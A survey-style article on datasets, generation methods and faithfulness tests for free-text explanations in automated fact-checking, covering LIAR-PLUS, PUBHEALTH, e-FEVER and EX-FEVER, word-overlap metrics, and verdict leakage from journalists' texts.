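# Free-text explanations in automated fact-checking: datasets, generation methods and tests of faithfulness, 2018–2023

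## What automated fact-checking does and what an explanation adds

Automated fact-checking uses software to assess whether spoken or written claims are true. The software takes a claim, looks for evidence about it and predicts a veracity label, or verdict, such as true, half-true, refuted or not enough evidence. A dataset released in 2018 pairs claims with journalists' written reasons for their verdicts, and since 2020 researchers have also tried to make the software produce such reasons itself, in ordinary language. The task is modelled on journalism, where organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain check public statements by hand. Checking a single claim can take a professional several hours or days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021).

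An explanation can give a reader reasons to believe the label, describe how the software arrived at it, or do both. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from explanations that only give reasons to believe the label.

### One claim from start to finish

In June 2010 Eric Johnson, a Republican candidate for governor, defended offshore drilling on his campaign blog while oil was still spreading through the Gulf of Mexico. He wrote that America's last major oil spill from a drilling accident had happened over 40 years earlier, in 1969. PolitiFact published its check of the claim ten days later (Mariano, 2010, *Johnson says last major drilling spill was in 1969*). *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), the first study of how to generate such explanations automatically, opens with this example.

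Guo and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. Claim detection means picking out statements that are worth checking and that evidence could settle. The date of the last major spill can be checked, whereas "We still need to drill" is an opinion. Johnson also wrote that tankers spill oil far more often than rigs do, a claim Mariano left for a later article. Software detects claims with a classifier that scores or ranks sentences.

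For evidence, Mariano read the newspaper column that Johnson's campaign offered as proof, went through a 71-page report from the American Petroleum Institute and interviewed three scientists. According to the report, the 1969 Santa Barbara blowout spilled an estimated 100,000 barrels, making it the largest marine well blowout in the country and the seventh largest in the world. Two other American blowouts, both in 1970, ranked eighth and tenth. The scientists said that a spill's volume has little to do with its impact. A program gathers evidence by searching Wikipedia, the web or some other collection of existing text and keeping the most relevant passages, a process that doesn't include interviews.

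Verdict prediction uses the evidence to assign the claim one label from a fixed list, and the label for Mariano's claim was False. The justification is the short passage at the end of the article. It states that the largest blowout did happen in 1969, but also cites the two in 1970 and much smaller spills that proved devastating.

The table in which Atanasova and colleagues print this example lists the ruling as "Half-True", but the ruling in Mariano's article is False, and PolitiFact repeated that ruling in a later article on the tanker claim. A reader who saw only the claim and the words "Half-True" could not notice the error. The justification in the same table, which concludes that singling out 1969 "makes no sense", should make a careful reader suspicious.

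### Why verdicts come with reasons

In Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), PolitiFact's founder concedes that reducing a complex fact-check to a rating is subjective, but defends the rating as a service to people who may not want to read a 1,000-word article. Readers who want to dispute the rating can turn to the article. PolitiFact, Snopes and other fact-checkers have signed a code, reproduced in Full Fact's *International Factchecking Network Code of Principles*, that commits them to giving sources in enough detail for readers to replicate the work. Guo and colleagues point out that simply calling a claim false often fails to persuade people.

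Researchers wanted the same from machines for several reasons, which require different kinds of explanation. Thorne (2022), in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, argues that a reader with the same context should be able to reach the same judgement independently, which requires good evidence, clearly presented. Thorne also appeals to algorithmic accountability, the principle that people who deploy an automated decision should be able to explain how it came about. This requires an account of how the software reached its decision. Atanasova and colleagues have a more practical motive. Fact-checking teams have limited resources, and writing the justification is the most elaborate part of their work. A journalist who wants a first draft may not care how the classifier reached its label, as long as the draft is correct.

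### LIAR and FEVER

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) released LIAR, a set of 12,836 short statements with PolitiFact's ratings, mostly from 2007 to 2016. There are six labels: pants-on-fire, false, barely-true, half-true, mostly-true and true. Pants-on-fire has 1,050 statements, and each of the others has between 2,063 and 2,638. Wang put 10,269 statements in the training set, 1,284 in the validation set and 1,283 in the test set. Each statement comes with the speaker's party, job and home state, the occasion, and a tally of the speaker's past ratings. The tally includes the rating of the statement being tested, so Wang tells users to subtract it. Leaving it in would cause leakage, meaning that the input would contain information that gives away the label and would be unavailable for a new claim. Wang's classifiers used no evidence. The best one working from the text alone got 27.0%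 of the test statements right, and adding all the metadata raised this to 27.4%, against 20.8% for always guessing the most common label. When Atanasova and colleagues later supplied the journalist's full fact-checking article, their best model reached a macro F1 (an accuracy-like score averaged over the six labels) of 0.323, which is better but still poor. LIAR-PLUS, a later extension, added the journalists' justifications.

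*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is larger, and its claims are artificial. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. They also altered claims by paraphrasing or negating them, making them more general or more specific, or swapping in a similar or dissimilar entity or relation. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim supported, refuted or not enough info. For the first two labels, they marked the sentences that justified the label. Checking the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, for example, requires a sentence from one page placing the riots in Los Angeles County and a sentence from another giving the county's rank. About 17% of claims require such combinations. The first baseline system chose the right label for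 50.9% of claims, but for only 31.9% when it also had to return the correct evidence. By 2019, the best system scored 68.5% on that stricter measure.

FEVER's claims have a flaw that makes the dataset a weaker base for explanations than its evidence requirement suggests. Annotators asked to write false claims tend to add negations. According to *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022), Schuster and colleagues showed in 2019 that negation correlates so strongly with "refuted" that a classifier given only the claim can do as well as one that also has the evidence. A system can therefore show a relevant Wikipedia sentence beside a label without having used that sentence to choose the label.

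Once the evidence has been found, choosing a label is similar to the older problem of predicting entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. Natural language inference (NLI) models do this, usually by choosing between entailment, contradiction and neither. The standard can be strict. A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships, and Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to answer "not enough info" in such cases. Fact-checking also requires a search for the evidence, which NLI models are given.

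### Kinds of explanation

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and sorted them into highlights, free text and structured explanations. Highlights are pieces of the input. One of their examples pairs the sentence "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" with the contradictory claim that the dog runs around his yard. A highlight might mark the words "track" and "yard". The free-text explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", adds common knowledge that a highlight could not supply because it appears in neither sentence.

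Selected sentences, like those in FEVER, are a coarser form of highlight. Guo and colleagues call retrieved evidence a rather weak baseline for a justification because it does not show how the evidence relates to the claim or which assumptions fill the gaps.

Some of the systems described in Kotonya and Toni (2020), *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, use logical rules as explanations. They search a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities, and return the rules that led to the verdict. For Johnson's claim, a rule might be that if a major drilling spill happened after 1969, the 1969 spill was not the last. This inference is easy to inspect, but it requires someone to have already encoded which spills were "major", which was the whole dispute.

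The distinction between selected sentences and free text is not sharp. Extractive explanations copy sentences from the source, while abstractive ones are newly written. Atanasova and colleagues built an extractive system, but its training target was the journalist's free-text justification. Wiegreffe and Marasović classify both LIAR-PLUS and PUBHEALTH, a similar dataset of health claims, as free text.

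### Faithful, grounded, plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the classifier to its label. Groundedness is whether the evidence supports the statements in the explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, regardless of how the classifier reached its label.

Suppose a classifier labels Johnson's claim false only because it contains the word "last", and most training claims with that word were false. A separate generator then writes that two of the world's ten largest marine blowouts happened in the United States the next year, 1970. The article supports this, so the explanation is grounded, and most readers would find it convincing. It is also unfaithful, because the 1970 blowouts did not affect the prediction. "The claim contains the word *last*" would be faithful, but hardly anyone would accept it as a reason. If the generator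 had invented a huge blowout in 1985, the explanation might be just as plausible but neither grounded nor faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn of roughly this situation in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argue that training a generator on human-written explanations favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. The training rewards resemblance to what a person wrote, and that person never saw the classifier. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who trusts one when reading a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Asking readers to rate faithfulness does not help either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

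Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wanted to measure faithfulness by degree, since any readable account of a neural network simplifies it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) builds on their definition and still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

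*Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) uses "faithfulness" more loosely, to mean roughly that the label and the justification are consistent. This is a much weaker property, and the generator in the example above has it because it agrees with its classifier completely.

### Which comes first, the label or the explanation

Eldifrawi and colleagues distinguish four ways to arrange label prediction and explanation writing, and the choice strongly affects whether an explanation can be faithful. In one arrangement, two separate models do these tasks, and neither receives the other's output. Errors are easy to trace, but the outputs can contradict each other, as when a claim is labelled true and the explanation says why it is false.

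Predicting the label first and passing it to the generator reduces contradictions between the label and the explanation. It also lets developers replace either component without rebuilding the other. However, the generator receives the label without the reasons for it, so if the label is wrong, a capable generator may write a convincing defence of it.

A joint model produces the prediction and the explanation from partly shared internal layers. The shared layers connect the two to some extent, but that extent has to be measured, because the two outputs can still draw on different parts of the input.

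The last arrangement puts the explanation before the label. Given the claim "The director of Interstellar was born in 1960", an example from Eldifrawi and colleagues, such a system first establishes that Christopher Nolan directed the film, then that he was born in 1970, and rejects the claim because one part of it is false. Eldifrawi and colleagues found that the most recent research was moving in this direction. This arrangement has the best case for faithfulness, provided that the final step receives only the explanation. A language model that writes out its reasons and then a label also has the claim in its input, and the label may already have been determined before it wrote the first word. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that any claim that a system is interpretable by design itself needs testing.

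### Scoring by word overlap

Most papers from this period score a generated explanation by comparing its words with those of the human justification. They usually use ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 to evaluate summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words they share. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Each can give a precision (the share of the generated text that matches), a recall (the share of the reference that matches) and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two). Papers often multiply these scores by 100.

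Take this pair:

- Reference: "the 1969 spill was not the last major spill"
- Generated: "the 1969 spill was the last major spill"

The reference has nine words, which form eight adjacent pairs. The generated sentence has eight words, which form seven pairs. Six pairs occur in both: *the 1969*, *1969 spill*, *spill was*, *the last*, *last major* and *major spill*.

Precision = 6/7 ≈ 0.86

Recall = 6/8 = 0.75

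ROUGE-2 F1 = 2 × (6/7 × 6/8) / (6/7 + 6/8) = 0.80

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both about 0.94, which is very high for a sentence that says the opposite of the reference. "Other large blowouts followed in 1970" is true and relevant, but it shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference, so its ROUGE-2 is zero.

METEOR (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005), which was designed for machine translation, gives somewhat more credit for paraphrase. It matches identical words first, then words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then synonyms. From the precision P and recall R of these matches it computes 10PR / (R + 9P), a mean weighted heavily towards recall. To penalise broken word order, it then reduces the mean by a fraction equal to 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³, where a chunk is an unbroken run of matches. In the example P is 1, R is 8/9, and the eight matched words fall into two chunks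 on either side of the missing "not". The mean is 0.899, and the penalty reduces it by less than 1%, to 0.89. In Banerjee and Lavie's tests on Chinese-to-English translation, METEOR's correlation with people's ratings was 0.964 for whole systems and 0.331 for individual sentences.

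## Justifications taken from published fact-checks: LIAR-PLUS and PUBHEALTH

ROUGE and METEOR require a human-written reference text for every claim. Paying journalists to write thousands of these would be expensive, but fact-checking websites had already published thousands. LIAR-PLUS takes its justifications from PolitiFact, and PUBHEALTH from eight fact-checking and news websites. Many of the flaws in these datasets arise because journalists wrote the texts for readers who could see the verdict, whereas a classifier is supposed to predict it.

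### How LIAR-PLUS extracts a justification

Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018), in *Where is your Evidence*, added one column to LIAR, Wang's set of PolitiFact statements. For each statement they took PolitiFact's article and applied a simple rule:

1. If the article has a closing section headed "Our ruling" or "Summing up", take every sentence in it.
2. If it has no such section, take the last five sentences of the article.
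3. Delete any sentence that contains the verdict or a word from a list of verdict-related words.

In one entry, the Florida Democratic Party claims in a TV ad that Rick Scott, then the state's governor, cut education to pay for tax breaks for big corporations. The label is half-true. The extracted justification has four sentences, the first of which repeats the claim. In the second, which begins "However, the ad exaggerates", PolitiFact objects to the ad's focus on "big, powerful, well-connected corporations". It adds in the third that many other kinds of business also benefited, and in the fourth that the causal link between the tax cuts and the education cuts is "murkier than the ad lets on". PolitiFact normally ends such a section with a sentence announcing the rating, but step 3 deletes that sentence.

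Four sentences is typical. Atanasova and colleagues counted 89 words in the average justification, against 904 in the average article.

Alhindi and colleagues acknowledged that using the last five sentences in step 2 added noise, since an article without a summary can end on anything. Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023) judged these substitutes below standard and removed them when they built LIAR++, a revised version of the dataset presented in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*. This left 6,451 entries, about half of the original.

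LIAR-PLUS also exists in two versions. According to notes published with the data, Alhindi and colleagues found that their first list of verdict-related words had missed a few, so they lengthened it and released a second version in October 2018. The paper's scores come from the first version, but the current public file is the second. Their conference poster shows scores for the second version only as a bar chart without numbers. Reported sizes also differ, from 12,679 entries in Atanasova and colleagues' work to 12,791 in *Fact in Fragments* (2025). Scores on "LIAR-PLUS" from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

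### The justification as an input

Alhindi and colleagues tested whether a classifier would predict labels better if given the journalist's justification as an input. They did not try to generate explanations. Two years later, Atanasova and colleagues used the same passages as the output for a model to produce. By 2024, researchers were treating the passages simply as human explanations. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) used them as samples for ChatGPT to rate.

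The 2018 experiment compared four inputs: the statement alone, the statement with its justification, the statement with metadata and scores for sentiment and emotion, and all of these combined. The logistic regression and support vector machine (SVM) models use counts of single words. The BiLSTM is a neural network that reads a text in both directions, and the P-BiLSTM uses one such network for the statement and another for the justification. For the two-label task, Alhindi and colleagues merged pants-on-fire, false and mostly-false (LIAR's barely-true) into "false" and the other three labels into "true". The table gives F1 on the test set, first for six labels and then for two.

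| Input | Logistic regression | SVM | BiLSTM | P-BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.25 / 0.61 | 0.23 / 0.59 | 0.23 / 0.60 | – |
| Statement and justification | 0.37 / 0.67 | 0.34 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.35 / 0.67 |
| Statement, metadata and extra features | 0.25 / 0.61 | 0.25 / 0.60 | 0.25 / 0.62 | – |
| Everything | 0.37 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.66 | 0.32 / 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.70 |

Adding the justification improves every model. For logistic regression, it raises F1 from 0.25 to 0.37 with six labels and from 0.61 to 0.67 with two. Metadata does not improve logistic regression and improves the other models very little.

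The paper's text reports a score of 0.35 on six labels for the BiLSTM with the justification as input, but the main results table lists 0.31 for that model and 0.35 for the P-BiLSTM. A second table, with scores for each label, is consistent with the first, so the mistake is probably in the text. For logistic regression with metadata, the text reports 0.38 with the justification and 0.26 without it. Those are validation scores, and the corresponding test scores are 0.37 and 0.25.

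### Verdict cues left in the text

The filter in step 3 removes sentences containing listed words, so it can miss a journalist's judgement that uses none of them. Examples are "The ad exaggerates" and, in the justification for a claim labelled false, the remark that the data "prove him wrong".

In a third, worse case, someone claimed that Donald Trump had given more money to Democratic candidates than to Republicans, and PolitiFact rated this mostly false. According to the extracted justification, the statement "contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts". The filter removed the label's name but left this wording, which is almost word for word PolitiFact's published definition of Mostly False.

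Alhindi and colleagues attribute their model's success on this claim partly to a contradiction between the two texts, since the justification has "more to Republicans" where the statement has "more to Democratic candidates". However, the model they were analysing was logistic regression on single words, which adds up a weight for each word under each label and cannot compare a phrase in one text with a phrase in the other. Its whole gain from the justification must therefore come from words that tend to accompany particular labels, regardless of the statement. The neural networks could in principle have compared the texts, but they scored no higher than logistic regression on six labels, so there is little sign that they did.

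The gain also varied by rating. Logistic regression's F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.38 for pants-on-fire and from 0.24 to 0.41 for half-true, but only from 0.31 to 0.35 for false. Stock phrases for particular ratings would produce a pattern like this, though pants-on-fire also had the most room to improve.

A direct test would have given the model the justification without the statement, but none of the four inputs does that. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, ran this kind of test on MultiFC, a dataset that pairs claims from fact-checking websites with web search results. For PolitiFact claims, a model reached a macro F1 of 0.520 from the search results alone, and adding the claim raised this only to 0.526. With the search results alone, it scored 0.597 on claims where Glockner and colleagues had detected text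 leaked from a fact-check, and 0.221 on the rest.

LIAR-PLUS was still difficult. An F1 of 0.37 is poor, and for about half of the validation statements, every model was wrong. Later models did better, and *ExClaim* (2023) cites an accuracy of 0.82 with two labels. A higher score on this dataset doesn't show whether a model has become better at weighing evidence or at recognising PolitiFact's phrasing.

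Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, trained a detector to sort articles into fact-checks, credible news and unreliable news. It classified up to 94.4% of full articles correctly, with the help of credibility ratings for their source websites. Chrysidis and colleagues then ran it on the evidence in LIAR-PLUS and four other datasets, and found that this evidence often contains text leaked from fact-checks or unreliable information.

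Longer word lists have not solved the problem. *Beware of deception* (2023) released LIAR-PLUS-PLUS (unrelated to LIAR++), a dataset in which an entailment model shortens each justification to one or two sentences. For the Rick Scott entry, the shortened version begins with the verdict cue "However, the ad exaggerates" and drops part of the reasoning, the sentence about the causal link. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), a study of how much a different kind of language model relies on its own justifications, masks a list of words that includes "true", "refuted", "incorrectly" and "no evidence", but not "exaggerates" or "misleading".

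Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, had annotators filter 2,982 PolitiFact articles by hand, deleting sentences in which the journalist interpreted the facts or hinted at the verdict. Each article took 20 to 25 minutes. Articles about false claims lost 25% of their text and articles about true claims 10%, so the amount of commentary also varies with the label. They then gave the full and the cleaned articles to three language models, without training them for the task. Macro F1 over five labels fell from 0.59 to 0.20 for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.48 to 0.21 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 0.37 to 0.26 for Mistral-7B, an average of 26 points. The paper reports a 22% drop in macro F1, but that figure matches its micro-F1 scores.

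The cleaning may have removed useful reasoning along with the hints, in which case the drop overstates the effect of leakage. But people could still label the cleaned articles. On a sample of 200, three annotators agreed well with one another and with PolitiFact (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), although they seem to be the people who did the cleaning. The study is the best evidence so far that models rely on journalists' commentary, but it concerns whole articles. Shukla and colleagues also report scores for LIAR-PLUS, but all six are identical to their scores for MultiFC. One set is almost certainly a copying error, so neither is safe to use.

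### How PUBHEALTH was assembled

In *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) wanted claims that take specialist knowledge to check. They scraped 39,301 items: 27,578 fact-checks from Snopes, PolitiFact, Truth or Fiction, FactCheck.org and Full Fact; 9,023 news stories from the Associated Press and Reuters; and 2,700 reviews from HealthNewsReview, a site that rated health journalism. Each item has a claim (the headline, for news stories), the full article, a passage that serves as the explanation and, where accessible, the texts the journalist cited.

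To find items about health, Kotonya and Toni compiled about 7,000 terms from sites such as the NHS and the Mayo Clinic and added 65 by hand. They kept an item if its article or claim contained more than three different terms. They based this threshold on the lowest count among Reuters health stories, all of which they regarded as relevant. The test is loose because the terms added by hand include "death", "hospital", "nurse" and "environment", so an article on any subject that used those four words would pass. They also removed claims shorter than 25 or longer than 400 characters, very short explanations, and claims or explanations that ended in a question mark.

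This left 11,832 claims, of which 5,326 come from the five fact-checking websites. The other 6,506, or 55%, are news headlines and reviews of health journalism.

The original items carried 141 different labels, which Kotonya and Toni reduced to true, false, mixture and unproven. Many of the mappings are uncontroversial, such as pants-on-fire to false and half-true to mixture, but some change what the label means. HealthNewsReview gave stars for the quality of a report, and they turned zero to two stars into false, three into mixture, and four or five into true. PolitiFact's "full flop", which means that a politician has reversed a position, became false, and "no flip" became true. They also mapped two nearly identical labels from Truth or Fiction to different classes, "truth! but resolved!" to mixture and "truth! but now resolved!" to true.

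One entry shows the effect of these choices. Its claim, dated December 2015, is that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a cooling cap to be marketed for reducing hair loss during chemotherapy. The FDA did so that month, but the claim is labelled "mixture", presumably because a reviewer gave the report three stars.

### Labels, sources and kinds of explanation

The table below combines Kotonya and Toni's label counts with their description of the passage taken from each website. The totals are recomputed from the rows.

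| Website | Passage used as the explanation | True | False | Mixture | Unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Opening paragraph | 2,132 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reuters | Opening paragraph | 1,971 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HealthNewsReview | Summary of the reliability judgement | 819 | 839 | 745 | 0 |
| PolitiFact | Comments on the ruling | 671 | 1,339 | 423 | 0 |
| Snopes | "What's true / what's false" or a concluding paragraph | 386 | 1,131 | 405 | 220 |
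| Truth or Fiction | Summarising paragraph | 132 | 172 | 120 | 72 |
| Full Fact | Conclusions | 65 | 39 | 16 | 48 |
| FactCheck.org | Summarising paragraph | 0 | 50 | 29 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **6,176** | **3,570** | **1,738** | **348** |

The paper gives 1,526 claims for mixture and 299 for unproven, but these figures don't match the rows of its own table and would bring the total for the four labels to 11,571 claims instead of 11,832. Kotonya and Toni also write that most of the claims are false, although 52% are true. The released files have a different total again. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, lists 12,288 rows, some with missing or stray labels that the loading code replaces with −1.

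Kotonya and Toni present the explanations as gold-standard texts that journalists wrote to explain a judgement, but state that they did not control for the purpose of each text, and the purposes vary widely. Some entries do explain a verdict. For the false claim that watching "Peppa Pig" for half an hour a day raises the chance of autism by 56%, the explanation is that neither the supposed Harvard study nor its author exists. For the claim that expired pancake mix is dangerously toxic, labelled "mixture", Snopes says it is true that mouldy mix can cause fatal allergic reactions but false that mix past its date is inherently dangerous to healthy people.

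Other entries only restate the verdict. One false claim is that, under Obamacare, Medicare covers hospital patients aged 76 and older only if their primary care physician admits them. The explanation is that Obamacare does not require this, with no reason given.

The news stories are a separate problem because nobody checked their claims. Kotonya and Toni assumed that headlines from reputable agencies were true. For the headline "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths", the explanation is the story's opening paragraph, in which a man who said he had lost his wife and son to tainted heparin, a blood thinner, urges lawmakers to protect patients. This repeats the headline with more detail. The label is also easy to misread, because the headline is true if the families testified, whether or not heparin killed anyone.

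AP and Reuters supply 4,103 of the 6,176 true claims, about two-thirds, and no claims with any other label. The label is therefore correlated with the source and the style of the explanation. A classifier can learn to label text as true because it is written like an agency report, and a generator can learn to explain true claims by retelling the news.

A program that used only this shortcut, always guessing the most common label for the claim's website, would be right for 7,699 of the 11,832 claims in the table, or 65%. Kotonya and Toni's best classifier was given the claim and the five most similar sentences from the article, and reached 69.7% accuracy on the test set. It used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific articles. The same system with BERT, a general-purpose model, reached 66.0%.

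This doesn't prove that the classifiers identified the source. BERT scored only 21.0% when given randomly chosen sentences from the article, which is evidence against that explanation, because random sentences should reveal a house style nearly as well as selected ones. That score is strange, though, since always answering "true" would give about 52% if the test set resembles the whole dataset. A fairer test of fact-checking would report accuracy with the agency stories excluded. Among the remaining claims, the most common label is "false", at 46%.

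Later researchers have often used only part of PUBHEALTH. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) combined it with about 3,500 medical claims from another collection and kept only claims with a "health" tag and one of three labels, which left 1,779 from the two sources. *Tell Me Why* (2024) uses the explanations, which for the agency stories are opening paragraphs, as a journalist-written gold standard for text written by large language models.

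### Doing without the finished fact-check

Glockner and colleagues argue that a realistic dataset needs evidence that is sufficient to justify the verdict and does not come from a published fact-check. In their survey, no dataset of real-world misinformation met both conditions. They rate the evidence in LIAR-PLUS as sufficient but leaked from a fact-check, because it is the journalist's conclusion. They rate the evidence in PUBHEALTH as unleaked but insufficient.

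The second rating applies to the documents that the journalists cited. It is often unclear how these bear on the claim without the journalist's explanation. For example, no document states that making COVID-19 vaccines will not kill half a million sharks. Fact-checkers rejected the claim that it would by showing that the claim rested on a false assumption about the vaccines' ingredients. Kotonya and Toni's classifier, by contrast, took its sentences from PUBHEALTH's articles, and the articles from fact-checking websites contain the journalist's conclusions. Chrysidis and colleagues therefore used 3,683 PUBHEALTH articles as examples of leaked text. They describe the dataset as coming from fact-checking websites, so if any AP or Reuters stories were among the 3,683, the detector learned to treat some ordinary news as leaked.

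Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection*, objected to both datasets because a finished fact-check exists only for claims that somebody has already checked. They extended LIAR-PLUS into LIAR-RAW, which attaches an average of 12.3 unverified reports, such as news stories, blog posts and user comments, to each of 12,590 claims. The system takes these reports as input, and the journalist's justification is used only for training and as the reference for the explanation.

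The task became much harder. Yang and colleagues' neural network reached a macro F1 of 0.289 on six labels, whereas in 2018 logistic regression had reached 0.37 using word counts from the journalist's summary. The reports can be wrong or irrelevant, and they lack the summary's verdict cues. Both must contribute to the difference, but no experiment has separated their effects.

LIAR-RAW is still in use. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use it in *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* to test a system that splits a claim into parts, writes one explanation for why each part might be true and another for why it might be false, and compares the two. Shukla and colleagues criticise LIAR-PLUS for leaking hints about the verdict, but when they tested their own system on LIAR-RAW, they gave it the journalists' explanations as evidence instead of the raw reports.

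## Explanations written for Wikipedia claims: e-FEVER and EX-FEVER

LIAR-RAW still takes its justifications from PolitiFact, so it can only cover claims that PolitiFact has checked. FEVER's annotators could write as many claims as they liked, but they only marked evidence sentences and did not explain how those sentences support or refute a claim. A sentence copied from its page may contain facts unrelated to the claim, or begin with "he" when the person is named two sentences earlier. If the verdict depends on two pages, the reader has to work out how they connect.

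Two later datasets include the free-text explanations that FEVER lacks. A language model wrote the explanations in e-FEVER (2020), and crowd workers wrote those in EX-FEVER (2023). Both follow the example of e-SNLI, which provided explanations for textual entailment.

### The precedent in e-SNLI

SNLI is a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs for training natural language inference (NLI) models. Each pair has a premise, a hypothesis and a label of "entailment", "contradiction" or, if neither applies, "neutral". In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had 6,325 crowd workers explain these labels. One premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", and its hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The worker explained the label "contradiction" by writing "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

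Workers saw the label first, highlighted the words that mattered, and then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. The web form rejected very short explanations and copies of the premise or hypothesis, but some workers still filled in templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues searched for these and had 11% of the explanations rewritten. They then graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment, partly because the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and leaves little to explain.

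People also justify the same label in very different words. Camburu and colleagues collected three justifications for each test pair and compared the third with the other two using BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation. The third justifications scored 22.51, and explanations from their joint model scored 22.40. But when they read the model's explanations for the first 100 test pairs, only about 35% were correct among the pairs it had labelled correctly. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) concludes that e-SNLI is not a reliable benchmark, because the variation in wording forces researchers to compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

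### e-FEVER: justifications by GPT-3

Dominik Stammbach and Elliott Ash built e-FEVER without human writers. *E-BART* (Brand, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) describes their system as having two parts. The first is an enhanced version of DOMLIN, a 2019 fact-checking system in which one BERT-based model retrieves evidence and another predicts the label. The second is GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which summarised the retrieved evidence as it relates to the claim. Stammbach and Ash used GPT-3 "few-shot", giving it a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training it further. The dataset covers 50,000 claims from FEVER's training set and 17,687 from its development set.

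When GPT-3 treated the evidence as insufficient, it produced the stock sentence "The relevant information about the claim is lacking in the context." Brand and colleagues call this a "null" explanation. About 19% of the training examples have null explanations, and removing them leaves 40,702 examples.

Some of these are plainly wrong, because the claim is labelled "supported" or "refuted". In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) deleted such cases before training models on e-FEVER, along with justifications that merely repeated a claim not labelled "supported". The two rules removed around 14% of the training examples. Neither involves reading the evidence, so other mistakes must remain.

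A model trained on these texts can reproduce GPT-3's stock phrases as well as its mistakes. E-BART, a joint model that Brand and colleagues trained on e-FEVER, correctly labelled the claim that CBS aired *The Millers* as supported. The evidence states that the series ran on CBS. The generated explanation repeats this but adds "however it does not say whether it was the network that aired it". Brand and colleagues present this as an example of the model indicating that it could not find relevant evidence, but the evidence settles the claim. One of Yang and colleagues' models, trained on a few hundred e-FEVER examples, contradicted itself by describing Guns N' Roses as American hard rock, then adding "however it does not say whether it is a rock band". The wording shared by the two explanations probably comes from GPT-3's justifications, which both models learned to imitate.

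ROUGE scores on e-FEVER therefore measure resemblance to GPT-3's output, and they also depend on whether null explanations are included. The version of E-BART trained without null explanations had a ROUGE-1 of 73.6 on development examples that also excluded them, and 59.4 when they were included. Its label accuracy fell only slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

Yang and colleagues compared e-FEVER with e-SNLI as training data by testing the resulting models on 19 other datasets. With 128 training examples per label, the language model OLMo-7B reached an average macro F1 of 64.2 on fact-checking datasets after training on e-FEVER, against 55.2 after e-SNLI. Explanations were mostly better after training on e-SNLI. For T5-Large, trained on each full dataset, an automatic "acceptability" score averaged 34.3 after e-SNLI and 19.1 after e-FEVER, but the scoring model had been trained on SNLI data.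 Human raters, who judged only explanations attached to correct labels, scored the same two models much closer together, at 0.678 after e-SNLI and 0.653 after e-FEVER on a scale from 0 to 1. By their judgement, training on explanations written by GPT-3 lowered quality only slightly.

### EX-FEVER: claims that need several pages

*EX-FEVER* (2023) questions the quality of GPT-3's justifications. Its claims are also meant to be harder than FEVER's, more than 87% of which need only one Wikipedia page. Crowd workers hired through Appen, an annotation company, produced the dataset after two weeks of training, and other workers inspected the results. Of the 61,265 claims, 33,524 draw on two pages connected by hyperlinks and 27,741 on three. They are split almost evenly among supported, refuted and not enough information.

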